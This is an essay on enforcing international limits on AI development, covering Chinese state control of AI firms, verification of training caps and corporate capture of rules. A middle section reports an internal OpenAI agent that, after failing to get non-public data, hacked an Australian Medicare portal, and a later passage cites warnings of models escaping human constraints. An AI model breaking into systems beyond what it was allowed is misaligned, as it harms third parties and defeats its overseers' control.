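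The American government put Z.ai on a trade blacklist in January 2025, alleging that it worked with China's military (eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO*). Z.ai said the decision had no factual basis. That November, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that made a similar accusation against Alibaba, which Alibaba denied. A White House official has also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on restricted Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). If true, that would breach American export rules and have an obvious commercial benefit.

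Private Chinese companies appear to sell to the army often. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined nearly 3,000 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024, and found that most suppliers with at least two contracts reported no state ownership. State contracts can also help a company's commercial business. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja and colleagues, 2023) found that facial-recognition companies produced more software for both commercial and government use after winning police contracts. A Chinese developer can therefore serve the state because the work is profitable, as American defence contractors do.

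### How the state controls the companies

Since August 2023 a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its model before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs this system. Its rules mainly concern content and do not apply to models that a company uses only internally. The regulator would therefore need new powers before it could use the register to enforce a cap on training.

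Any company in China with three or more Communist Party members is supposed to have a Party organisation. Outsiders can seldom tell how much this organisation influences a private company's decisions.

Officials can also restrict staff travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports. Such restrictions protect technology, but they make it harder for a company to recruit and for researchers to warn foreigners about a violation of international limits.

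Chip policy has hurt the companies more. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged them from buying Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed them to buy, to help Chinese chipmakers. In August of that year, the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei chips. The attempt failed, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, and the model was late. American controls add to the companies' expenses. During DeepSeek's second fundraising, the price in China of a server with eight advanced Nvidia chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most countries, 智东西 reported.

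The most effective way to influence Z.ai and Moonshot may be through their need for money. Moonshot had to unwind its overseas holding company after regulators acted, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. Z.ai needs approval from the securities regulator and the stock exchange to sell shares in Shanghai. If either company breached an AI limit, officials could delay its fundraising without going to court.

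Chinese regulators have imposed large losses on companies before. In November 2020 they stopped the listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before its shares were due to start trading. The listing would have raised at least $34 billion. In 2021 Alibaba paid a fine of 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. That summer the government removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it listed in New York. It also banned companies from teaching school subjects for profit, which destroyed most of the large private tutoring industry.

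This crackdown shows that Beijing can overrule even its richest companies, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing would do so consistently. In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes how Chinese regulation of technology companies swings between neglect and harshness. In her account, officials hold back until leaders signal their displeasure, then compete to show zeal. The leaders relent when the economic damage grows too great. The government eased the crackdown in 2022 as growth slowed. Beijing would have to enforce an AI limit consistently, even when the economy was weak.

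### The export controls drafted in October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need a licence to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the draft exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026).

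The rules could delay the kind of hosting deals that Z.ai and Moonshot want with foreign cloud companies, at least for models whose weights are not yet public. They might also let officials stop a dangerous open release before it became irreversible, and an international agreement could use that power. But the ministry listed preventing misuse as only one of its aims, and the proposal would not stop a company from training a more powerful model at home.

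### Chinese views on slowing down

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It said that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival, but it did not commit China to slowing down. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The journal is written for officials and has no need to reassure investors or win foreign customers, so the essay is better evidence of concern within the Party than a speech at an international summit.

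Weeks later, Chinese researchers at a forum in Hong Kong rejected Altman and Amodei's calls for a slowdown. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who runs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. Gao wanted restrictions to focus on making systems trustworthy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026).

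The two positions are compatible because an official can fear losing control of AI and still prefer tests and safeguards to a limit on how fast it is developed, particularly one that would leave China permanently behind. Other Chinese scientists have gone further than Gao. In 2024, Turing Award winner Andrew Yao joined Western researchers in calling for international red lines, including a ban on AI that copies or improves itself without human approval.

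Chinese companies have promised less than their American competitors. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but it was not among the twelve companies whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored the following year.

### Would Beijing comply or cheat?

This suggests that China could make its AI companies comply with international limits more easily than the United States could. Its government does not have to win a vote in a divided legislature or wait years for courts to settle a company's appeal. If the leadership decided that a training cap was in its interest, it could threaten a developer's funding, chips and licences at once.

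Dodge and Hochberg argue, by contrast, that China wants AI arms control because Beijing "intends to cheat" and because China is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else. They expect that American courts would enforce a treaty in the United States, while the Party would make sure that Chinese developers ignored it. They also think inspectors could not verify an agreement, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing campaign.

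Both arguments assume that Beijing controls its companies, but they differ on what Beijing wants. Suppose a government with tight control achieves compliance 95% of the time when it wants to comply and 5% when it doesn't. A government with looser control achieves 70% and 40%, because some companies disobey it and others refuse to help it cheat. With these invented numbers, tight control produces more compliance only if the chance that the government wants to comply is above 58%.

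Dodge and Hochberg offer little direct evidence of China's intentions. They rely on China's conduct under trade agreements, German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms treaties. Two Soviet cases they don't discuss would support their argument better. The Soviet Union voted for whaling limits while its fleets ignored them, and it ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 ban, which had no inspections. But it also destroyed the missiles that the INF Treaty banned, with American inspectors watching. The Soviet record therefore suggests that compliance depends on the terms of an agreement as well as the character of the government that signs it.

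Gao's remarks also fit their argument badly. If Beijing wanted a slowdown so that it could cheat, a government adviser would have had good reason to welcome the American proposals. The remarks fit a simpler explanation, that many influential people in China want to catch up and distrust limits proposed by those who are ahead.

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing tools, software and cloud computing instead of pursuing a treaty. They cite estimates that these chokepoints could last five to ten years. But they could also make a treaty easier to enforce, since the United States could let China buy some chips while it complied and cut off the supply if it cheated. If China had already lost access to everything, it would have less to lose by cheating.

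### Local competition and uneven enforcement

The central government's control is weaker than either inference assumes, because local governments do much of the enforcing and want AI companies to succeed. In March 2025, state funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Z.ai. After the company listed, the Beijing Municipal Government boasted in *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) that the listing put the city at the forefront of the global race in large models. In July 2025, Xi publicly asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. An official who had attracted a developer to a city would have reason to overlook an oversized training run there, even if Xi wanted it stopped.

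Something similar happened with air pollution, where local officials used to collect the readings by which the central government judged them. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone and colleagues (2022) found that reported levels of one major pollutant rose by about 35% immediately after automatic monitors began sending data straight to Beijing. This suggests that officials had been hiding much of the pollution.

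River monitoring led to a subtler kind of evasion, because a station can detect only pollution released upstream of it. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) found that local governments enforced the rules much more strictly on factories just upstream of a station than on those just downstream. Productivity at the upstream factories fell by about 24% relative to the downstream ones. Under an AI limit, officials might likewise enforce the rules only at the data centres that Beijing measured.

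Bitcoin mining is a closer parallel because it also uses large numbers of computers. China banned it in 2021, but the ban did not end this profitable business. China's measured share of the world's mining fell to zero that July and was back above 20% by September, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which thought that miners had been hiding their location. A frontier training run would be harder to hide because it needs far more equipment in one place than a small mining operation.

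The best test of how China behaves under a treaty may be the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. China had agreed to stop producing CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, by 2010. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) traced at least 40% to 60% of an unexpected global rise in emissions after 2012 to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Foam makers told undercover investigators that they used the gas because it was cheap and worked well. The Chinese government initially disputed the scale of the problem, but it inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and by 2019 emissions from the region had returned to their earlier level.

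The foam factories defected for profit, and local enforcement failed to stop them. Beijing acted once foreign scientists had exposed the violations. The case is not evidence that China's government can simply order compliance, or that it signs treaties in order to break them. But Beijing gave up little by closing some foam factories. It would find it much harder to shut down a model that its army wanted, or a company in which the national AI fund had voting rights.

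## Detecting violations by companies and by secret state programmes

Outsiders trying to detect a forbidden AI training run would have to look for chips, electricity use, new products and people willing to talk, because training gives off no gas they could trace, as foreign scientists traced CFC-11 emissions to China. Companies need customers, so they usually leave more such evidence than armies do.

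### What a commercial developer reveals

When a company sells a model, customers can see its price, test it against other models and publish the results. A sudden jump in ability might mean that the company has trained a larger model than the rules allow, though better data or algorithms could also explain it. Competitors would have the expertise to notice the jump and a reason to complain.

Other traces come from the company's spending, buildings and staff, and some of them remain even if it never releases the model.

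| Trace | What it can reveal | Available for an unreleased model? |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and benchmark results | How capable the model is | No |
| Customers | What people use it for | No |
| Company filings | Total spending on computing | Yes, but months later |
| Job advertisements | New kinds of work | Yes |
| Power contracts and building permits | The size and location of data centres | Yes |
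| Employees | What the company is training | Yes, if they are willing to talk |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to find data centres holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The search covered only large sites. Finding the chips' owners was easier, and Epoch AI linked 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to specific companies. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Much of the computing power that outsiders cannot locate may therefore be privately owned.

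Employees know the most, but they can lose their jobs or shares for speaking out. In May 2024, after press reports, OpenAI dropped exit agreements under which former staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company.

### Models that stay inside the company

When a company uses a model only for its own research, it doesn't need to publish prices or test results that could reveal the model to outsiders. Outsiders would see the products that the model helped to design only months later, and those products might themselves comply with the limit. They could still see the data centre, but the building looks much the same whether its chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model.

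Outside evaluators with employee-like access, such as METR's team at Anthropic, can examine internal models, but only at companies that let them in. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to send a state agency regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Because the developers write these summaries, the agency depends on their honesty and on how closely they watch their own models. The law also protects employees who report such dangers.

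In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and Australia learned of it only when OpenAI sent an email almost three months later. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data.

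The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. The team warned Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it. It sent the warning to an email address the agency keeps for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

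Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). OpenAI apologised for the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026).

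OpenAI eventually reported the breach itself, but it was not hiding a treaty violation. A company that had deliberately exceeded a limit would have more reason to stay silent. The case also suggests that a developer may not know for weeks what its own models have done, so a duty to report violations promptly would achieve little unless developers also had to look for them.

### What a quarterly chance of detection means

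Suppose outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering a violation in each quarter. The chance that it stays hidden for a year is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the quarterly chance of discovery is 50%, the chance that it stays hidden falls to 0.5⁴, or about 6%. These rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones for AI. Discovery takes five quarters on average at the lower rate and two at the higher one. Longer delays make restraint harder to sustain, as the repeated game showed.

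Several weak detection methods together can be as effective as one strong one. If satellites, electricity records and informants each have a 20% chance of exposing a violation, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. In practice the failures may be related. A government that controls what its citizens say may also control its power companies, so informants and electricity records could fail for the same reason.

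### Why states refuse inspections

A state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states seldom do. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack the base, or how weak its other defences are. An agreement needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

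A simplified version of their model shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose an agreement is worth 20 to a state. In each period, a secret weapons effort would cost it 1 and have a 10% chance of success, and success would be worth 60. Before counting the possible loss of the agreement, the expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. The state loses the agreement if the effort succeeds, because everyone then sees the weapon, or if the other side detects the effort first. If the chance of detection is t, the chance of losing the agreement is 0.1 + 0.9t, and cheating stops being worthwhile once t reaches about 17%. If the weapon were worth 120, t would have to reach 50%.

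Now suppose the state can safely allow inspections that give a 30% chance of detection, but anything more intrusive would expose it to attack. It can accept a ban on the weaker weapon, but no agreement on the stronger one is possible, even though both sides would save money by not building it.

The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state could safely allow as much access as its rival needed. Agreements fail in the model because inspections would also expose military secrets near the forbidden activity, not because of distrust alone.

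Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases. It had ended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow him. American analysts had missed much of Iraq's earlier nuclear work, and the world learned of other hidden programmes only when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. By 2002 the analysts took the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding its programmes, and the United States invaded the following year. A state can therefore suffer for a violation it has ended if it considers the inspections that would prove this too dangerous to accept.

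The trade-off also helps explain which weapons governments have limited. Between the world wars, Britain opposed broad inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The great powers still agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

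The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Coe and Vaynman picked them for variety, not at random, so other arms races may have had different causes. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opposition is fierce mainly because each side's hawks demand inspections that the other side cannot safely accept. The nuclear record suggests that armed services and contractors also had their own reasons to oppose limits.

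### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet leadership expanded its biological weapons programme around the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. It created Biopreparat, an organisation that openly made vaccines and other medical products while secretly developing weapons. The defence ministry also ran its own laboratories. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later estimated that about 60,000 people worked in the whole programme at its height, roughly half of them in Biopreparat.

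Alibek and some of his colleagues in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed that the United States secretly had one too, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. The Soviet programme was a security-driven defection, based partly on this mistaken belief.

The civilian cover worked because vaccine factories use much of the same equipment as biological weapons factories. American satellites photographed suspicious buildings, but the pictures could not show what people did inside.

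The first strong public clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government publicly questioned this explanation in 1980, but some Western scientists found it plausible for years. One of them, the biologist Matthew Meselson, later led a team that investigated in the city. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), the team's paper, showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip of land downwind of the military site on the same day.

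The decisive evidence came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme in detail. British and American leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), they were reluctant to go public because they wanted to end the Cold War with Gorbachev and did not want to damage him. Norwegian whalers had stayed silent about Soviet catches for a similar reason. Western experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that year that the programme had existed.

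About 58 quarters passed between the treaty's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection. A secret has a 50% chance of lasting that long if the chance of discovery is about 1.2% per quarter, far below either rate in the earlier example. Western governments were suspicious throughout the 1980s, so this figure describes the chance of obtaining convincing proof. Access remained incomplete even after the defection. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas stress in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) that Russia never opened its main military biological sites to foreign visitors.

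A state could hide a secret AI programme in a similar way, by placing it inside an ordinary technology company. Unlike the Soviet programme, which depended on no comparable foreign supplier, an AI programme would need many advanced chips that only a few factories can make.

### Whether trade secrets create the same problem

After the Soviet programme came to light, governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would put national security and confidential business information at risk without reliably detecting violations. American drug companies had also worried that inspectors would learn their methods.

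Chemical companies were more willing to accept inspections. American manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and helped to design its rules, which protect confidential information during visits. They had a commercial reason to support it, because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined. Since it came into force in 1997, international inspectors have visited civilian chemical sites thousands of times.

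Trade secrets are usually easier to protect than military ones because the inspector does not have to be a rival. A national regulator does not sell AI models, and a court can punish an official who leaks a company's methods. A government could also compensate a company for the risk of a leak, whereas no payment would make up for a leak that caused a state to lose a war. If inspections carry a 1% annual chance of leaking a method worth $10 billion, the expected cost is $100 million a year, which the government could reimburse.

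This advantage shrinks when the inspectors come from abroad. A company may fear that a foreign official will pass its methods to a foreign competitor, and its government may see the same leak as a military loss. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections of civilian firms with no role in defence to pose few security risks, but AI developers fit that description less well as they take on military work.

Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the computers that train the most advanced models away from those that run AI for the armed forces, as a partial solution for superintelligence. Inspectors could then examine the training site without seeing military work. In the trust dilemma they describe, detection need not be certain, but a company that wants to outsell its competitors may need closer monitoring.

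### Proposed ways to verify an AI limit

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and divided the inspectors' task into three parts: watching the chips they know about, following new chips from the factory, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. The proposals cover the first part more than the other two.

| Method | What it can observe | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Where chips go after manufacture | Chipmakers and buyers |
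| Data-centre inspection | How many chips a site has and how it uses them | The host government and the operator |
| Hardware guarantees | What a particular chip has computed | Chip designers that all sides trust |
| Satellite images | Large data centres, mainly from their cooling equipment | Nobody at the site |
| Electricity records | Sites with high and steady power use | Power companies |
| Interviews, informants and spies | Plans, projects and the purpose of a building | Individuals with inside knowledge |

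A registry is practical because so few companies make the necessary parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory those chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to an approved data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) notes that data centres also need many other specialised components, so suppliers' records could point to undeclared sites.

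Inside an approved data centre, inspectors could count the chips, install cameras and measure power use and network traffic. They could also repeat part of a declared training run to check that it produces the reported result. If doubts remained, they could have the chips switched off. These measures would work equally well on company and state chips in such a data centre, but only a government can give foreign inspectors permission to enter.

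Hardware guarantees would move some of this checking into the chips. In the design Aarne and Petrie discuss, each AI chip has a small additional processor that can confirm how the chip has been used or block forbidden uses. Rival countries would have to trust that the processor contained no hidden flaw. One option is to include two processors, each made by a different group of countries, and lock the device if their outputs disagree.

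Factories could also make compromised devices, so inspectors would test a random sample. If they test one device in 1,000 and a batch contains 1,000 compromised ones, they have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of testing at least one of them. Testing one in 200 would raise that chance to more than 99%. Aarne and Petrie still expect some people to obtain small amounts of computing power outside the system, and they want national intelligence agencies to keep looking for larger violations.

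People can reveal violations that technical monitoring cannot detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) includes whistleblowers, spies and official interviews among the methods that would be ready within a year. Insiders exposed the Soviet programme only after many years, so an agreement could not count on someone coming forward soon enough.

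A limit on AI research would be harder to check than a limit on training, because researchers can develop new ideas without a large facility. It would also be harder to check than whaling, where international observers on ships could see the whales. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods and ranks them partly by their drawbacks, including loss of privacy. A company might object to the expense of such monitoring, while its researchers would have to work under it every day.

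### How likely is a covert project to be found?

The best evidence concerns the size of a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect sites with computing power equal to at least 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, if nobody is trying to hide them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts, and between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide are that large. Detection becomes much harder below this size. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

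Whether this is good enough depends on the cap. At typical efficiency, a site with 10,000 H100s performs about 4 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second. It would reach the strictest cap among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, 10²⁴ calculations, in about three days, and the loosest, 10²⁷, in about eight years. Satellites would therefore be much better at enforcing a loose cap than a strict one. But a loose cap may have to become stricter, because better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computing.

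Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also think countries can probably see each other's frontier projects fairly well today, because training takes many thousands of advanced chips. They warn that this could change.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project give a more optimistic estimate in Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that they estimate the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. They expect a project using the hidden 1.5% to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The blog's author wrote some of Plan A, so this is a sympathetic summary.

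The 1.5% estimate would equal about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think public records could leave around a million, or 5%, unaccounted for. The 1.5% estimate may be lower because Plan A gives both governments access to the chipmakers' customer records. Plan A also assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, so its estimate is of limited use for judging an agreement that officials enforce half-heartedly.

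*Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that they "continue to have substantial uncertainty". Their estimate depends on both how much computing power a state could hide and how quickly it could make progress with it. A state that stole better algorithms from its rivals might need less than a decade.

No technical study can settle how much of this uncertainty a government should accept. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, points out that the number of inspections each side proposed in the nuclear test-ban talks was a political judgement. A government may sign an agreement that leaves 1.5% of the chips unaccounted for if it expects a hidden AI project to need ten years, but it will probably refuse if it thinks those chips could give its rival a decisive lead in two.

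## Corporate influence on international rules, from tobacco to AI standards

Inspectors can check compliance only with the rules that governments have written, and companies try to shape those rules before anyone enforces them. Cigarette makers left an unusually full record of their attempts to do this. AI companies now lobby legislatures, sit on standards committees and pay for election campaigns.

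### Theories of capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and use it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule costs 50 million people $2 each and brings five companies $20 million each. The companies will lobby hard for it, while few of the people who pay will learn about it. Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks and stricter where trucks competed more directly with railways.

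Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), because an industry can benefit from a rule that is also good for the public. Seat belt makers, for example, gain from a law that requires seat belts, but the law also saves lives. Under their test, a critic needs evidence of what the public interest required, evidence that the industry deliberately worked against it, and evidence that this effort plausibly changed policy.

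Captured rules can be too weak for everyone, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture, or strict in ways that mainly burden rivals. Bruce Yandle explained the second pattern in 1983 using the example of American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because legal shops were closed. Politicians could help the bootleggers while repeating the Baptists' arguments.

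Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, stood to gain commercially when it joined health campaigners in supporting an American tobacco law that passed in 2009. The law could reduce smoking, but competitors called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising make it hard for other brands to win customers from the market leader.

### Tobacco companies and the World Health Organization

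American lawsuits in the 1990s forced cigarette companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. In 1999 Gro Harlem Brundtland, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), asked four experts to search them for attempts to interfere with its work. Their report, *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities at the World Health Organization* (2000), concluded that the companies had tried for years to subvert the WHO and had often concealed their role.

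Philip Morris executives met in Boca Raton, Florida, in 1988 and drew up a plan to shift the WHO's attention to other health problems. Tobacco companies told poor countries that tobacco control was a rich-country concern, and they funded a growers' association that lobbied delegates in the name of farmers. They also tried to turn other UN agencies against the WHO and to cut its tobacco control budget. A lawyer with ties to the industry attacked the WHO's priorities in the press while sitting on a committee of its regional office for the Americas.

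The companies also prepared for unfavorable research. The WHO's cancer agency was running a ten-year study of passive smoking, costing $1.5 million to $3 million. Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz found in 2000 that Philip Morris had planned to spend $2 million in one year on countering it. The study estimated that living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 16%, but it was too small for this result to be statistically significant. Before the full results came out in 1998, a British newspaper reported that passive smoking did not cause cancer, although the lack of a statistically significant result does not show that there is no risk.

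The inquiry had excellent evidence of intent because executives had written down their plans. It had weaker evidence that the campaign changed the WHO's policies, and could not measure by how much.

### How a testing standard can weaken a limit

Tobacco companies had a clearer success with technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a network of national standards bodies, and governments often write its voluntary standards into law. Stella Bialous and Derek Yach found in *Whose standard is it, anyway?* (2001) that the industry dominated ISO's tobacco committee. An industry research association developed the test methods, and the committee adopted them.

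The ISO test measures the tar and nicotine from a cigarette smoked by a machine. Smokers often take bigger puffs than the machine does and cover the tiny air holes in the filter with their lips or fingers. Canada introduced a more intense test to allow for this.

| Setting | ISO test | Canadian intense test |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each puff | 35 ml | 55 ml |
| Time between puffs | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
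| Air holes in the filter | Open | Blocked |

The Canadian machine draws 110 ml a minute, about three times as much as the ISO machine. From 2004 the EU limited tar to 10 mg per cigarette as measured by the ISO test, so the choice of test determined which cigarettes were legal. In 2018 the Dutch public health institute tested 100 brands with the Canadian settings and found at least twice as much tar as under the ISO settings. An American government test had used settings similar to ISO's since the 1960s, so the tobacco companies did not invent them to deceive the EU. But the companies had good reason to keep these gentler settings after research exposed the problem.

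A cap on training compute would likewise depend on how compute is counted. If the count left out compute used to generate training data, a developer could shift much of its work to that stage and keep an otherwise forbidden model formally below the cap.

### The tobacco convention and Article 5.3

Governments negotiated the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control between 2000 and 2003. During the talks, British American Tobacco, Philip Morris and Japan Tobacco offered a voluntary marketing code as an alternative. Henry Waxman, a member of the US Congress, compared a Philip Morris submission with the American negotiating position and complained that the government had adopted most of the company's requests. Some governments had a financial interest in the industry themselves. The Japanese government owned at least half of Japan Tobacco, and officials from China's state tobacco monopoly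 helped to represent China.

The companies still lost on several main points. The convention requires health warnings that cover at least 30% of the packet and a comprehensive ban on tobacco advertising, except where a country's constitution prevents one. It also allows no reservations, so a member can't exempt itself from a rule as whaling countries did. African governments negotiated as a bloc for stronger terms, with help from health groups. The United States signed the convention in 2004 but has never ratified it.

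Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control obliges governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary, to make those meetings public, and to refuse partnerships and gifts. They also advise governments to treat state-owned tobacco companies like private ones, which addresses the conflict of interest in Japan and China.

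The parties have applied the rule firmly at their own meetings. They declined to admit Interpol as an observer after it accepted €15 million from Philip Morris International in 2012 for anti-smuggling work. National governments have done less. Gary Fooks and colleagues found in 2017 that most had implemented few of the recommendations. In a 2023 index of industry interference, more countries' scores worsened than improved from the previous edition. Campaign groups compile the index from public evidence, so a country with an active press may look worse than a secretive one.

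Companies also found ways around the rule. In 2017, Reuters reported from internal documents that Philip Morris International wanted countries to send fewer health officials to treaty meetings and more officials from ministries such as finance and trade, who tend to care more about tobacco taxes and exports.

The convention's effect on smoking is uncertain too. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2019) found no significant change in the worldwide trend in cigarette consumption after governments adopted the convention. Consumption fell faster than expected in rich countries but rose in poorer ones, perhaps because companies moved their marketing there.

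Governments could apply the tobacco guidelines' rules on publishing meetings and refusing gifts to their dealings with AI companies. But they could not limit contact with these companies as strictly, because the companies hold most of the information about frontier models. The guidelines also rest on the premise that the tobacco industry's interests can never be reconciled with public health. It is hard to argue the same about AI, which helps doctors as well as hackers.

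### What AI policy experts reported

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about industry influence in the United States. The experts came from government, universities and think tanks, and some were in Europe. None worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

Interviewees described agenda-setting as an important form of influence in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence through universities in 10. Companies set the agenda partly by framing AI development as a race. They also promoted their own safety policies as a model for the law. In nine interviews, interviewees raised the control of information, such as how little OpenAI published about GPT-4.

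Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, but they feared that regulation would be too weak or absent. Only three interviews covered the use of regulation to keep out competitors. One expert dismissed the idea because a new entrant that can afford a billion-dollar training run can also afford to follow the rules. Another doubted that AI companies wanted such barriers yet, because their products were not yet a commercial success. Anthropic's revenue has since made that reason out of date.

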